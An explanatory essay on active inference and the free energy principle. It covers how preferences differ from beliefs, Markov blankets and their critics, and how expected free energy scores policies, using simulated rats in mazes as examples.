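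A 2022 textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston describes preferences as beliefs about what the agent will do and encounter, but calling a distribution a "belief" doesn't settle its direction of fit. *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology* (Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer, 2022) responds to the worry that active inference has no mathematical term for desire. According to Junker and colleagues, the paper identifies desire-like terms within expected free energy. Wilson and colleagues agree that an agent can believe it is in one state while desiring an observation it hasn't yet had. In 2020, Yon and colleagues had suggested that models with separate predictions about the world and about possible actions might restore the distinction between belief and desire, but warned that the unification of mind and nature would then be only partial.

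Keeping C in its own array isn't enough to keep desires distinct from beliefs, because the agent might learn C by counting observations, like the rat that came to prefer shocks to harmless signals. In simulations by Sajid and colleagues, an agent that ran into obstacles more often than it reached its goal learned to seek the obstacles. If the same observations update expectations and preferences in the same way, the agent will come to prefer whatever it expects. Junker and colleagues therefore argue that preferences need their own learning rule that does more than count observations.

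Some supporters of the free energy principle, including Friston at times, deny that there are any goals or desires, a picture of the mind that philosophers call a "desert landscape". Junker and colleagues answer that the principle may mean only that living things behave as if they minimised free energy. On this reading, the brain could produce this behaviour by any mechanism, including one with desires. Klein similarly argues that describing a phenomenon mathematically doesn't show how it works. Likewise, the models with a C show that an agent with separate preferences is possible, but not that the brain works this way.

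### Form and use

These arguments suggest that a distribution is a desire because of how the agent uses it to compare options, whatever its mathematical form. For example, the rat's four probabilities, which include 0.907 for cheese and 0.002 for a shock, could equally be a forecast of what it will observe next. If a programmer changed one sign so that policies scored worse when they led to outcomes with a high probability under C, the same numbers would describe what the rat dislikes.

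However, "used to compare options" is too broad a condition on its own, because the rat also uses A and B to compare turning left with turning right. The rat's choice would change if we edited B so that a right turn leads to the shock arm, or edited C so that the rat prefers shocks. But B only specifies the consequences of each turn, while C ranks them. Experience should also correct B if it is wrong, but a shortage of cheese is no reason to correct C. Both of Junker and colleagues' conditions are therefore necessary.

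*Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets*, a forum post, uses a looser standard. It treats a goal as a strong prior that the agent has to fulfil by acting, and draws no sharp line between goals and firmly held beliefs. The predicted arm position that a reflex brings about would count as a goal by this standard, because it has the direction of fit of a desire, even though it involves no choice between actions.

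A desire also doesn't have to affect every choice. In an entirely blue world, every policy leads to blue, so the agent's preference for red adds the same amount to every score and has no effect on its choices. It still counts as a desire, because if the agent learned of a red patch it could reach, the preference would make it more inclined to go there.

But a stored C that nothing uses is neither a desire nor a belief. A programmer could remove the function that scores actions from Heins's program and have the agent choose by habit alone, so that P(π) = σ(ln E). The C array would still be in memory, with four values labelled "preferences" and the highest assigned to cheese. Swapping cheese's value with shock's would not change what the agent infers or does, in this maze or any other. C would no longer be a desire, because the agent wouldn't use it to rank outcomes, and it wouldn't be a belief,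 because the agent wouldn't correct it from experience or use it to predict anything.

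## Staying in preferred states without choosing between actions

The preferences in the habit-only version of Heins's program have no effect because of where C, the preference term, appears in the equations of the standard discrete model. The same is true of other habit-only agents that use this model.

### Why stored preferences can be idle

The argument rests on three premises:

- An agent infers hidden states by lowering the variational free energy of its observations so far, and that quantity does not contain C.
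- C affects the probabilities of policies only through expected free energy, G.
- The agent selects its actions according to the probabilities of policies.

If the agent's prior over policies ignores G, then changing C changes none of its actions.

Torresan and colleagues write out the free energy in full, so it is easy to check that C is missing. For each policy, the formula contains the agent's current beliefs about hidden states, the likelihood of the actual observations (A), the transitions (B) and the belief about the starting state (D). The agent then updates its policy probabilities:

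Q(π) = σ(ln P(π) − F_π)

Here P(π) is the prior probability of the policy, and F_π is the free energy of the observations so far, assuming the agent is following that policy. Suppose the rat has left the junction and sees a wall. The probability of seeing this wall is 0.9 if the rat is going right and 0.1 if it is going left. If both policies start out equally probable, the formula gives "go right" a probability of 0.9. The rat has worked out what it is already doing without using its preferences.

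Preferences enter the model when the modeller specifies P(π). Torresan and colleagues call setting P(π) to σ(−G) "one of the key moves" of active inference. In their version of G, C appears only in the risk term, which measures how far the predicted states are from the preferred ones. The other terms concern uncertainty and learning. A modeller who uses the habit prior E instead of G leaves C out.

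Such a rat can still eat on every trial if it has a strong habit of turning right and the cheese is always on the right. It would turn right even if it liked shocks, though someone watching might conclude that it does so because it likes cheese.

However, the full free energy also contains the term D_KL[Q(π) ‖ P(π)], which compares the agent's current beliefs about policies with its prior over policies. If a modeller builds that prior from the expected free energy G, the preferences C enter the free energy through this term. Free energy can therefore involve preferences in these models, but only because the modeller put them in the prior. This does not settle whether the free energy principle requires that prior.

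The argument also doesn't cover models that build preferences into the agent's predictions. *What is value* replaces the cost functions of control theory with prior beliefs, and its agents act to minimise variational free energy itself. Changing such an agent's preferences means changing its generative model, which can alter its behaviour without involving G.

### Settling into a steady state

A ball in a bowl of thick oil rolls to the bottom and stays near it, even if someone keeps shaking the bowl. Its motion follows a simple equation:

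dx/dt = −kx + noise

where x is the ball's distance from the centre and k is the strength of the pull toward it. If the noise has a variance of 2Γ, the steady-state density is a bell curve with a variance of Γ/k. With k and Γ both equal to 1, the ball is about 7.4 times as likely to be at the centre as two units away.

The surprise of each position is kx²/2Γ plus a constant, and its slope is kx/Γ. Multiplying the slope by −Γ gives −kx, the ball's velocity when there is no noise. Saying that the ball rolls down its own surprise is therefore another way of writing the same equation. Friston and colleagues generalise the result to any system with a steady-state density. They divide its average motion into a descent on surprise, a circulation along lines of equal surprise, and a correction term. The circulation, which they call "solenoidal" flow, is how the ball would move if stirred oil carried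 it around the bowl at a constant height.

They then interpret low surprise as high value, because a system's most probable states are by definition characteristic of it. On this interpretation, the ball prefers the bottom of the bowl. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (Friston, Da Costa and Parr, 2020) refers to the "goal states encoded by the steady-state density".

This reading has the advantage that a researcher can in principle measure the preferences by watching where the system goes, instead of having to write them down. But the density depends on the surroundings as much as on the system. If someone shakes the bowl harder, so that Γ doubles, the ball is only 2.7 times as likely to be at the centre as two units away. The ball hasn't changed, yet its "preference" for the centre is much weaker. A high density also doesn't show whether a system likes a place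 or is unable to leave it. A prisoner spends most of the day in a cell, so the cell is a highly probable state, but the prisoner doesn't prefer it in the ordinary sense.

A defender could reply that the relevant density covers a longer period, such as the prisoner's whole life, or covers a whole species. That helps with the prisoner, but someone must then decide which period to use. A person can also spend a whole life in poverty without preferring it.

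Simulations usually go in the opposite direction. Friston, Da Costa and Parr explain that a modeller first writes a generative model, including its priors, and then solves the equations to create a system that settles into the corresponding steady state. So the modeller chooses the preferences before the system occupies any states.

Even if we accept the probability density over the ball's positions as a set of preferences, the ball doesn't choose between actions. The slope of the bowl at its current position and the shaking determine where it goes next. It doesn't predict what would happen if it rolled the other way.

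### Markov blankets and kinds of particle

The ball may seem too simple to be a fair test, since the free energy principle concerns things with an inside and an outside. The Markov blanket between the two is a set of states b that makes the internal states x and the external states y independent of each other once b is known:

P(x, y | b) = P(x | b) P(y | b)

For example, if we already know the state of a cell's membrane, we learn nothing more about the cell's interior by observing the fluid outside. The blanket consists of sensory states, which the internal states do not directly influence, and active states, which the external states do not directly influence. Friston and colleagues compare the cell's surface to sensory states and the protein filaments beneath it to active states.

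Even simple physical systems can have a Markov blanket. *The Markov blankets of life* describes two pendulums hanging from a movable beam. Each pendulum affects the other only through the beam, so the beam is a Markov blanket between them. The paper calls their behaviour "mere active inference" and warns against concluding that a system is autonomous just because it has a blanket. *The Problem of Meaning* notes that researchers have also described pebbles and Watt governors, which regulate the speed of steam engines, as minimising free energy.

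In *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) draw finer distinctions. They use "particle" for anything with internal states and a Markov blanket, if its most likely internal states encode a probability distribution over what is outside it. A particle can be as large as an animal.

| Kind of particle | Definition | Example or comparison |
|---|---|---|
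| Inert | Has no active states | A statistical filter that estimates hidden states |
| Active | Has active states | A single cell |
| Conservative | Active, with negligible noise in its own states | A thermostat or noise-cancelling system |
| Strange | Conservative, with internal states that its active states do not directly influence, and that encode beliefs about its actions as well as the outside world | A fish searching for food |

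All strange particles are conservative, and all conservative particles are active. Only strange particles appear to infer their own actions. Their internal states receive no direct signal from their active states, so their actions are among the hidden causes of what they sense. According to the paper, the fish believes only that it moves through the water in a way that happens to bring food to its mouth, and its actions make this belief true. To an observer, it seems to be searching for food.

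The paper refers to preferences well before it introduces strange particles. It describes a conservative particle's most likely paths as "preferred trajectories" and treats the long-run density over its sensory paths as encoding preferences. It also derives a form of expected free energy for these particles, so their behaviour can look like a search for information and preferred sensations. But the derivation describes the paths the particle takes, and does not require the particle to calculate anything or consider other paths. The paper repeatedly says that particles "look as if" they have purposes, because nobody can observe their internal states from outside the blanket.

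An agent can also infer its own actions without choosing between them. In one of the paper's simulations, a strange particle moves a jointed arm to produce something like handwriting. The modellers gave it a prior belief about a repeating sequence of points that attract its finger, and its movements fulfil the resulting predictions. It infers the movement it is making, but doesn't compare writing one letter with writing another.

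Unlike the agent that writes, which has a goal but no alternative actions to choose between, an agent in another simulation selects where to look. It views a face that might be upright, inverted or rotated, and directs each of its eight eye movements to the place with the lowest expected free energy. The modellers had turned off its preferences to show how it sought information.

### Objections to the steady-state reading

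Critics have also questioned whether the mathematics supports this way of describing systems. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) point out that the literature defines Markov blankets in two ways. The causal definition requires that internal and external states never influence each other directly, while the statistical definition requires that they be independent given the blanket in the steady-state density. They give examples of systems that satisfy each definition without the other.

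For example, suppose a wave of nutrients passes a cell and changes its membrane, which then changes the cell's interior. An hour later the membrane is back to normal, but the interior and the surrounding fluid both still carry traces of the wave. They remain correlated even though they never touched, and the present state of the membrane doesn't explain the correlation.

Biehl and colleagues also prove by counterexample that the "free energy lemma", a central step in a 2013 paper by Friston, is false when taken at face value. The lemma states that one can rewrite the motion of internal and active states as a descent on the free energy of beliefs that the internal states encode. Friston also infers that these beliefs match the correct posterior because the divergence between the two has a slope of zero. But a constant nonzero divergence also has a slope of zero, so the beliefs could still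 be wrong.

One way to repair the argument is to rule out circulating flows that link different groups of states. Biehl and colleagues show that under a strict version of this assumption, the states form a chain in which sensory states no longer directly influence internal states, and active states no longer directly influence the outside world. It is then doubtful whether the terms "sensory" and "active" still fit.

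In their reply, Friston, Da Costa and Parr write that some of the observations "are correct and none confound the FEP" (the free energy principle). They say that the principle applies only where both definitions of a blanket hold, and concede that early papers did not make this explicit. They also propose a less restrictive condition on the circulating flows, which lets sensory states affect the inside and active states affect the outside. On their account, the counterexamples fall outside the class of systems they had in mind. This keeps the mathematics valid by narrowing its scope, so pointing out that a system has a boundary and persists is no longer enough to show that the principle applies to it.

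Friston and colleagues later define the beliefs encoded by internal states as equal to the correct posterior, so the gap between the two is zero by definition. They ask whether calling the resulting motion "inference" is then just "teleological window-dressing". They answer that the most likely paths of these systems are also the solutions of a Bayesian filter, a standard method for estimating hidden states from a stream of data. This mathematical connection concerns estimation, and a system can estimate well without choosing between actions.

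In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) studied the simplest suitable case, weakly connected linear systems with noise, and found that the conditions held only for a very narrow range of parameters. To meet them, a system needed a symmetry between perception and action that would be highly unusual in a living thing, since organisms and their surroundings usually affect each other in quite different ways.

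They also object that the theory describes average motion given the present state of the blanket, and so ignores how the system got there. They compare this to the claim that a population maximises its evolutionary fitness on average. Even if that were true, it would be little help in predicting what a particular animal will do next, because that depends on the animal's own history.

*Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) disputes both objections. It argues, for instance, that it is not a completely faithful reading of the principle to treat the absence of circulating flows across the boundary as a general feature of physical systems. Friston also replied that linear systems are a poor model of living ones.

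Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues (2022), in *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium*, tested two nonlinear systems. One was a pair of Lorenz systems (sets of three equations known for chaotic behaviour) connected through one variable in each. The researchers simulated ten million trajectories and measured how much information the internal and external variables shared once the blanket was known. This would be zero with a true Markov blanket, but it was close to zero only when the two systems were disconnected. Friston and others had earlier found a blanket in the same system by approximating its probability density with a bell curve, although they had not claimed that the exact system had one.

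The other test used networks of six units that switch between two values, with 10,000 random sets of connections for each condition. The networks reached equilibrium and had perfect blankets when their connections were symmetrical. Networks with asymmetrical connections stayed out of equilibrium, and those further from equilibrium tended to be further from having a blanket. This poses a difficulty for a theory of living things, which are never at equilibrium while alive.

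Both systems had only six variables, and larger ones may behave differently. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) argues that the probability of finding a Markov blanket approaches 1 as the number of variables grows. Aguilera and colleagues regard this kind of claim as speculative until it is tested in larger systems. If it is right, almost every large system contains a blanket, so having one is even less useful for distinguishing an animal from a cloud.

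A more promising reply is to stop relying on the steady state. The path-based version of the theory requires the whole history of the inside to be independent of the whole history of the outside, given the whole history of the blanket. This deals with the nutrient wave, because the membrane's history includes the moment when the wave passed. The independence holds if the inside and outside don't directly influence each other and the noise affecting each is independent. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) accepts that the steady-state version covers only a "particular" class of objects that interact weakly or sparsely with their surroundings, and says that moving to paths resolves several of the objections.

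A philosophical objection remains even where a blanket exists. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2020) distinguish "Pearl blankets" from "Friston blankets". A Pearl blanket, named after Judea Pearl, is a tool for identifying which variables in a model matter for predicting others. A Friston blanket is supposed to be a real boundary between an agent and its environment. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the evidence supports the use of Pearl blankets, which can support few philosophical conclusions, and that Friston blankets need assumptions beyond the mathematics. In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) welcome the distinction but see a continuum between the two.

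The choice of boundary determines whose preferences are being described. If a modeller draws the blanket around the ball, the steady-state density describes what the ball prefers, but if they draw it around the ball and bowl together, the same movements belong to a different "agent". The model of the rat in the maze does not depend on a blanket or a steady-state density. Biehl and colleagues state that their criticisms do not apply to models that assume from the start that an agent minimises free energy, and a modeller who writes down the rat's C makes that assumption.

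### Thermostats and reflexes

A thermostat is a harder case because its target does affect what happens. If someone raises the target from 20 °C to 22 °C, the heater produces more heat and the room warms up.

The continuous form of active inference, in which movement cancels prediction error, works in much the same way. For a single sensation y and prediction μ, the relevant part of the free energy is ½w(y − μ)², where w is the precision of the sensation. Moving the action a in the direction that lowers this quantity gives:

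da/dt = −w (dy/da)(y − μ)

The term dy/da is the effect of the action on the sensation. If turning up the heater raises the temperature and the room is colder than predicted, an agent following the formula turns up the heater. The reflex that bends an arm to match the brain's prediction follows the same rule.

*PID Control as a Process of Active Inference with Linear Generative Models* (Baltieri and Buckley, 2019) connects this scheme to PID control, the most familiar method in control engineering. A PID controller responds to the present error (the proportional term), the error accumulated over time (the integral term) and how fast the error is changing (the derivative term). Engineers use PID controllers in motors and heating systems, and biologists have used them to explain how bacteria and amoebae move toward chemicals.

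A controller that responds only to the current error can settle short of its target. Suppose it is 10 °C outside, and a room stays one degree warmer than outside for each unit of heat supplied. If the controller has only a proportional term, it might supply four units for every degree the room is below its target of 20 °C. The room then settles at 18 °C, where the error of two degrees produces eight units of heat, just enough to hold it there. Adding an integral term, which responds to the accumulated error, fixes this because that error keeps growing until the heater supplies the ten units needed for 20 °C. The derivative term helps prevent overshooting.

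To get all three terms from active inference, the agent must predict not only the sensation but also its velocity and acceleration. *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference* (2019) assumes that action affects each of these equally, with dy/da equal to 1, and arrives at:

da/dt = −w₀(y − μ) − w₁(y′ − μ′) − w₂(y″ − μ″)

Here one prime marks a velocity and two mark an acceleration. Integrating both sides over time turns the error in y into an accumulated error (the integral term), the error in velocity into a present error (the proportional term), and the error in acceleration into the error's rate of change (the derivative term). The precisions w₀, w₁ and w₂ set how strongly the controller responds to each term.

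The equivalence with PID control depends on a simple model. *Predictive Coding* (2021) uses a linear model in which each sensation equals the hidden state apart from noise. *Active Inference in Robotics and Artificial Agents* (2021) similarly finds that its active inference controller becomes a controller with proportional and integral terms in a limiting case. The result shows that a PID controller, which does no planning, can be an active inference agent, but it doesn't show that all active inference is PID control.

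*Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference* also simulates an agent that pushes a block to a target. The agent's model describes the block as if an imaginary spring and damper were pulling it there. The agent's estimates of the block's position and velocity are very inaccurate. The block still reaches the target, even when an outside force disturbs it, because the controller only needs to push it in the right direction. Yon and colleagues described the same trade-off for a hand reaching for a mug.

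These examples show that a preference can cause action without expected free energy. A set point can drive regulation even if the controller doesn't predict and compare the outcomes of different actions. A household thermostat, for example, switches the heater on whenever the room is too cold. It doesn't predict the temperature with the heater on and with it off, then pick the better option.

A device that did make those predictions would behave almost identically in an ordinary room, but it would behave differently if someone replaced the heater with an air conditioner. The thermostat would switch the air conditioner on because the room was too cold, and keep it on as the room got colder. A device that compared predictions, and had learned what the new machine did, would leave it off. An engineer could also solve this problem by giving the thermostat a routine for learning whether its output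 warms or cools the room, but the thermostat would still respond only to the present error, without comparing alternatives.

Such a controller can't solve the T-maze. Suppose the rat predicts a strong smell of cheese and acts to remove the error. Turning right strengthens the smell if the cheese is on the right and weakens it by the same amount if the cheese is on the left. While both are equally likely, the average of dy/da is zero, so the formula favors neither turn. Walking to the cue doesn't reduce the error either, because there is no cheese there. So the rat would stay at the junction despite its strong preference and large error. To go to the cue, it has to predict that reading it now will lead to cheese later.

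### Observers that cannot act

A passive observer may have preferences but no outputs. For example, a rat could be in a glass box on a cart that someone else pushes through the maze. The rat can see the cue, work out where the cheese is and predict whether the cart will reach it. Its C still gives cheese a probability of 0.907.

This is close to what Friston and colleagues call an inert particle, which receives sensory input but has no active states. They show that its internal states behave like a Bayesian filter, such as the software that tracks an aircraft from radar signals. They add that nobody could tell from outside whether an inert particle was minimising free energy, because its internal states have no measurable effect. Their example is the interior of a black hole. They use this point to resist panpsychism, the view that everything has a mind, by limiting claims about minds to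 particles that act.

The rat on the cart could compare each observation with its preferences, C, and keep a record of how well things were going. The preferences would then affect its internal states, unlike the array that Heins's program would store and never read, but they still couldn't affect where the cart went.

Adding expected free energy would not help by itself. The rat has only one policy, sitting in the box, and the softmax function gives a lone policy a probability of 1 whatever its score. Changing C would change G, but the probability of sitting in the box would stay at 1.

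Now suppose the box contains two buttons that aren't connected to anything. If the rat's B correctly represents both as having no effect, the two policies lead to the same predictions and get the same score, so C can't favour either. But if the rat wrongly believes that the buttons steer the cart left and right, the policies get different scores, and its preference for cheese determines which button it is likely to press. It would then be choosing between actions, even though neither button affects where it goes.

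## How expected free energy scores possible actions

The buttons in the rat's glass box did nothing, but the rat could still choose between them because it expected them to steer the cart in different directions. Expected free energy, G, uses such expectations to give each policy a single score, and lower scores are better. To use G, an agent needs at least two policies and a transition table, B, whose entries differ between actions. It also needs a likelihood, A, to work out what it would observe in the states it predicts.

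### Counterfactual depth

An agent can have several actions, and can even predict the future, without meeting these conditions. *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers* (Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy, 2020) compares three imaginary organisms to show the difference. The first is a simplified bacterium that expects to be surrounded by nutrients. It swims straight ahead while its prediction error is falling and tumbles in a random new direction when the error rises. It chooses between these two actions by comparing its present error with the previous one, without working out where either action would take it.

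The second organism has extra layers that track slow, regular changes such as day and night. It can slow its metabolism before the cold arrives, so it predicts the future, but it doesn't compare the outcomes of different responses.

Only the third organism has what Corcoran and colleagues call temporal or "counterfactual" depth, meaning that its model represents what it would observe under different policies. If strong sunlight dried up its food, it could work out before tumbling that tumbling is riskier in a sunny place than in a shady one.

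Corcoran and colleagues reserve the word "cognition" for this third organism. All three minimise free energy, so that alone can't distinguish thinking from other kinds of adaptation. The third can simulate an action without performing it. It can also act to gain information, which requires predicting what an observation would reveal. Corcoran and colleagues accept that their criterion may seem too strict, but they would count bacteria as cognitive if experiments showed that bacteria seek information to plan their movements. A reader who rejects this use of the word can still accept that an agent can't evaluate G without a model of what its actions lead to.

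### Calculating the score

Suppose the rat is at the junction and has not yet seen the cue, which is perfectly reliable in this version. It scores the policy "go to the cue, then turn right" as follows.

1. It rolls its beliefs forward. The cheese is equally likely to be in either arm. B moves the rat to the cue and then into the right arm but leaves the cheese where it is, so the even odds carry over to both steps.
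2. It predicts its observations. For each observation, it multiplies the probability of every state by the matching entry in A and adds up the results, which gives Q(o|π). It expects "left" or "right" with equal probability at the first step, and cheese or a shock with equal probability at the second.
3. It compares those predictions with C by averaging ln P(o|C) over them. Under the preferences set out earlier, cheese has a log probability of −0.097 and a shock −6.097, so the turn to the right averages −3.097.
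4. It adds the value of information. For each possible observation, the rat works out how far its beliefs would move, and it averages these movements. As before, reading the cue is worth about 0.69.
5. It sums the results over the time steps and reverses the sign, so that better policies get lower scores.

In symbols:

G(π) = Σ_τ E_Q[ln Q(s_τ|π) − ln P(o_τ, s_τ|C)]

Here E_Q averages over the states and observations the agent predicts for time τ under policy π. P(o, s|C) is a joint distribution over observations and states that uses the agent's preferences about observations in place of its predictions about them.

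Sajid and colleagues turn variational free energy, F, into expected free energy, G, by making two changes. First, they replace the observation that the agent has already made with an average over observations it might make. Second, they measure the agent's beliefs against a model that contains C instead of a model of what happens under a policy. *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026) also contrasts G with F, since the observations in G lie at future time steps and the agent uses G for planning.

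The rat has to average over possible observations because it can choose its policy but not what it will observe. If it scored each policy using only the observation it liked best, both arms would get a perfect score, since either might hold the cheese. If it used only the most probable observation, it would treat a 51% chance of cheese as a certainty.

Belief change also plays the opposite role when the agent looks ahead. Moving far from the prior belief raises F, through the term called complexity, but a large expected move counts in a policy's favour in G. The two are consistent because an agent that already has an observation should move its beliefs no further than the evidence warrants, while an agent still deciding where to look gains by going where the evidence will be strong. For example, the cue that pointed the right way four times in five moved the rat's belief from 0.5 to 0.8,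 at a complexity of 0.193. Before the rat reads that cue, the information it should expect to gain is also 0.193, and this counts in favour of reading it.

### Two ways to divide the score

Papers usually divide G in one of two ways. The first starts by writing the joint distribution P(o, s|C) as P(s|o) P(o|C). For a single time step, this gives:

G = −E_Q[ln P(o|C)] − E_Q[ln P(s|o) − ln Q(s|π)]

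The first average is the pragmatic value, which some papers call extrinsic value. If P(s|o) equals Q(s|o, π), the belief the agent would hold after following the policy and observing o, then the second average is the epistemic value, which is the expected KL divergence between the agent's belief after the observation and its belief before. G is then the negative of the sum of the pragmatic and epistemic values.

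The second division follows from Bayes' rule, which can be written as an equality between two ratios:

Q(s|o, π) / Q(s|π) = P(o|s) / Q(o|π)

An observation makes a state more probable by the same factor as the state makes the observation more probable. Replacing the left-hand ratio with the right-hand one inside the epistemic value, and then grouping the terms, gives:

G = D_KL[Q(o|π) ‖ P(o|C)] + E_Q[H[P(o|s)]]

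The first term is risk, the divergence of predicted from preferred observations. The second is ambiguity, which is how uncertain the agent would remain about its observation even if it knew the hidden state. The entropy H, or average surprise, measures this uncertainty.

The two divisions give the same total when the agent's posterior, Q(s|o, π), is exact, because the step between them uses Bayes' rule. An agent that only approximates the posterior will underestimate the epistemic value in the formula above by the average KL divergence from the exact posterior to the approximate one. The approximation doesn't affect risk and ambiguity, because neither contains the posterior.

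A different discrepancy arises when the agent has preferences over hidden states. Da Costa and colleagues show that risk over states equals risk over observations plus the divergence between the posterior the agent would reach under the policy and the one it would reach if it started from its preferred states. They treat this divergence as close to zero so that modellers can use either kind of risk. That is reasonable when observations reveal the state, but when they reveal nothing, the divergence makes up all of the risk over states. For example, a rat that wants to be near cheese it can't smell or see has a reason to favour one arm of a maze over another, and the approximation would remove that reason.

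Epistemic value is the uncertainty of the predicted observations minus the ambiguity, so an action with low ambiguity can still provide little information. A rat facing a well-lit wall that it knows perfectly has no ambiguity and learns nothing. Switching on a light in the dark, an example from Da Costa and colleagues, both reduces ambiguity and provides information. Epistemic value is high where the rat can't predict what it will see but could interpret it. For the cue that is right four times in five, the uncertainty is 0.693 and the ambiguity is 0.500, which gives the epistemic value of 0.193 found above.

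In the second division, the risk term includes the uncertainty of the predicted observations, so risk is not just pragmatic value with the sign changed. If two policies have the same average log preference, the one with less predictable observations has lower risk.

### Learning how the world works

The rat has so far known A, the table that connects states to observations. If it has to learn A, an observation can tell it about the table as well as about the present state. Da Costa and colleagues call the expected information about states "salience" and the expected information about parameters "novelty". Novelty enters G as one more term to subtract:

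−E_Q[D_KL[Q(A|o, s) ‖ Q(A)]]

When the agent learns A by counting, the gain from one more observation is approximately ½(1/a − 1/a₀), where a is the count for that observation in that state and a₀ is the total for the state. Averaging this over n possible observations gives (n − 1)/2a₀. If a place can produce two different observations, the gain from another visit is 0.05 when the total is 10 and 0.005 when it is 100. The agent therefore has less reason to revisit a place as it becomes familiar, even without a separate rule for exploration.

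*Sophisticated Inference* tests this in a maze of 64 squares, some of which give a mild shock. A rat that doesn't know which squares are dangerous, and has no preference about where it goes, visits nearly every square in 64 moves. Without the novelty term, it makes one move, returns to its starting square and stays there. When the rat also prefers to be near the centre, it explores more selectively, and within four visits to the maze it has learned enough to plan the shortest safe route.

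The approximation works well only for large counts, though, and these simulations start the counts at 1/64. For a square with two possible results, the formula gives a first visit a value of 16. The exact value cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, because that is the most information an observation with two possible results can carry. The error hardly matters for a rat driven only by curiosity, which will try new squares first either way, but it could matter a good deal for a rat that weighs novelty against a shock with a penalty of 1.

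An agent may also be unsure which of several models is correct. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* adds a further term for the expected information about a model's structure. In its simulations, the agent must discover the rule behind correct answers in a puzzle with three coloured balls, and the new term favours the observations that best distinguish between the possible rules.

### Special cases

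When every policy offers the same amount of information, the epistemic terms do not affect the ranking, and G reduces to expected utility with log preferences as the utilities. If preferences are flat, every policy has the same pragmatic value and the agent seeks only information. Statisticians follow the same principle when they choose the experiment they expect to learn the most from.

Sajid and colleagues tested flat preferences by removing the reward from FrozenLake, a standard test problem in which an agent crosses a grid of ice with holes in it. The active inference agent kept exploring to improve its model, whereas an agent using Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning method, did not. But a Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, which also tracks its uncertainty, behaved much like the active inference agent. Exploring without reward therefore seems to depend on representing uncertainty,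 which other methods can do too.

When observations reveal the state exactly, expected free energy reduces to risk, an objective that engineers call KL control. If the agent also prefers all states equally, the best policy spreads the agent's future states most evenly, which *Sophisticated Inference* links to the principle of maximum entropy.

Outside such cases, no fixed table of rewards for states can reproduce G. A cue is worth 0.69 to a rat that has not read it and 0 to a rat that has, even if both are in the same place. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) therefore treats G as a utility that depends on the agent's beliefs.

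### When active inference maximises reward

*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) shows when an active inference agent takes the same actions as a reward maximiser. Torresan and colleagues cite this proof from its 2023 publication. The standard of comparison is "Bellman optimality", which requires that, in every state and at every time, the agent's choice gives the highest expected total of future reward.

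The proof assumes that preferences have the exponential form described earlier and that the agent knows the transition probabilities and the rewards. It also lets β, the strength of the preferences, grow without limit, so that only the most rewarding states keep any probability under C. Under these conditions, the standard scheme, which scores fixed sequences of actions, is Bellman optimal when it plans one step ahead, but not always when it plans further. A recursive scheme called sophisticated inference is optimal over any finite number of steps. Both results also hold when the agent has to infer the state. If several actions would earn equal reward, the agent picks the one that maximizes the entropy of its future states.

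The standard scheme fails when the agent plans further ahead because it gives weight to later actions that the agent would abandon once it saw where it had ended up. For example, no fixed sequence of actions amounts to "go wherever the cue points", and "go to the cue, then turn right" finds the cheese half the time, the same as turning right without visiting the cue. A rat using the standard scheme may still visit the cue, but only because it values the information for its own sake. If β is large enough, even a small penalty for visiting the cue would outweigh the value of that information and keep the rat away.

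Most simulated agents are some distance from this limit. Their preferences are soft enough that both information and reward affect which action they choose, and many of them have to learn the transitions or likelihoods that the proof assumes are known.

### Predicting one's own beliefs

In *Sophisticated Inference*, the agent predicts how its beliefs will change as well as what it will observe. The paper sums up the question it asks as "what would I believe about what would happen if I did that". Its score is recursive:

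G(now) = risk + ambiguity of the next step + E[G(later)]

To score a visit to the cue, the rat imagines seeing "left" and updates its beliefs as if it had. It then scores each turn using those imagined beliefs, and finds that going left would almost certainly bring cheese. It does the same for "right", then averages the two results, weighted by the probability of each cue. The score for visiting the cue now includes the value of the cheese that follows.

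Recursion also prevents double counting. In the standard scheme, the agent predicts its later beliefs without accounting for what it would observe along the way. A policy of reading a reliable cue twice would score 0.69 for each reading, although the second gives the rat no new information. A sophisticated rat updates its beliefs after the first imagined reading, so the second scores zero.

The paper compares sophisticated and unsophisticated agents, simulated as rats in a T-maze with a cue that is right 95% of the time. Each rat has 32 trials of two moves, and after the first couple of trials the reward is always on the left. The sophisticated rat visits the cue with confidence until trial 16, when it starts going straight to the reward. The unsophisticated rat is less confident and switches at trial 10, so it does slightly better on this measure. A third rat, which ignores information,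 sometimes stays in the centre and learns nothing.

The ranking changes when the cue is given an unpleasantness of 1, compared with 2 for the punishment. The sophisticated rat still goes to the cue and switches at trial 12. The unsophisticated rat never leaves the centre, so it avoids every shock but never gets a reward. This is good evidence that looking beyond an immediate unpleasant outcome can help. But the sophisticated rat planned two moves ahead and the unsophisticated one only one, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of predicting one's own beliefs from the benefit of looking further ahead.

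Planning depth alone can determine whether an agent reaches its goal. In the 64-square maze, rats that knew where the shocks were and cared only about avoiding them and reaching the centre got stuck behind a barrier when they planned one or three moves ahead. When they planned four moves ahead, they took the shortest path, even though it sometimes led away from the centre.

### The cost of searching

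The computation needed to plan grows quickly with the number of steps ahead. That rat could step in one of four directions or stay put, so it had 625 possible sequences of four actions and 390,625 of eight. A sophisticated agent also has to branch over the observations that might follow each action.

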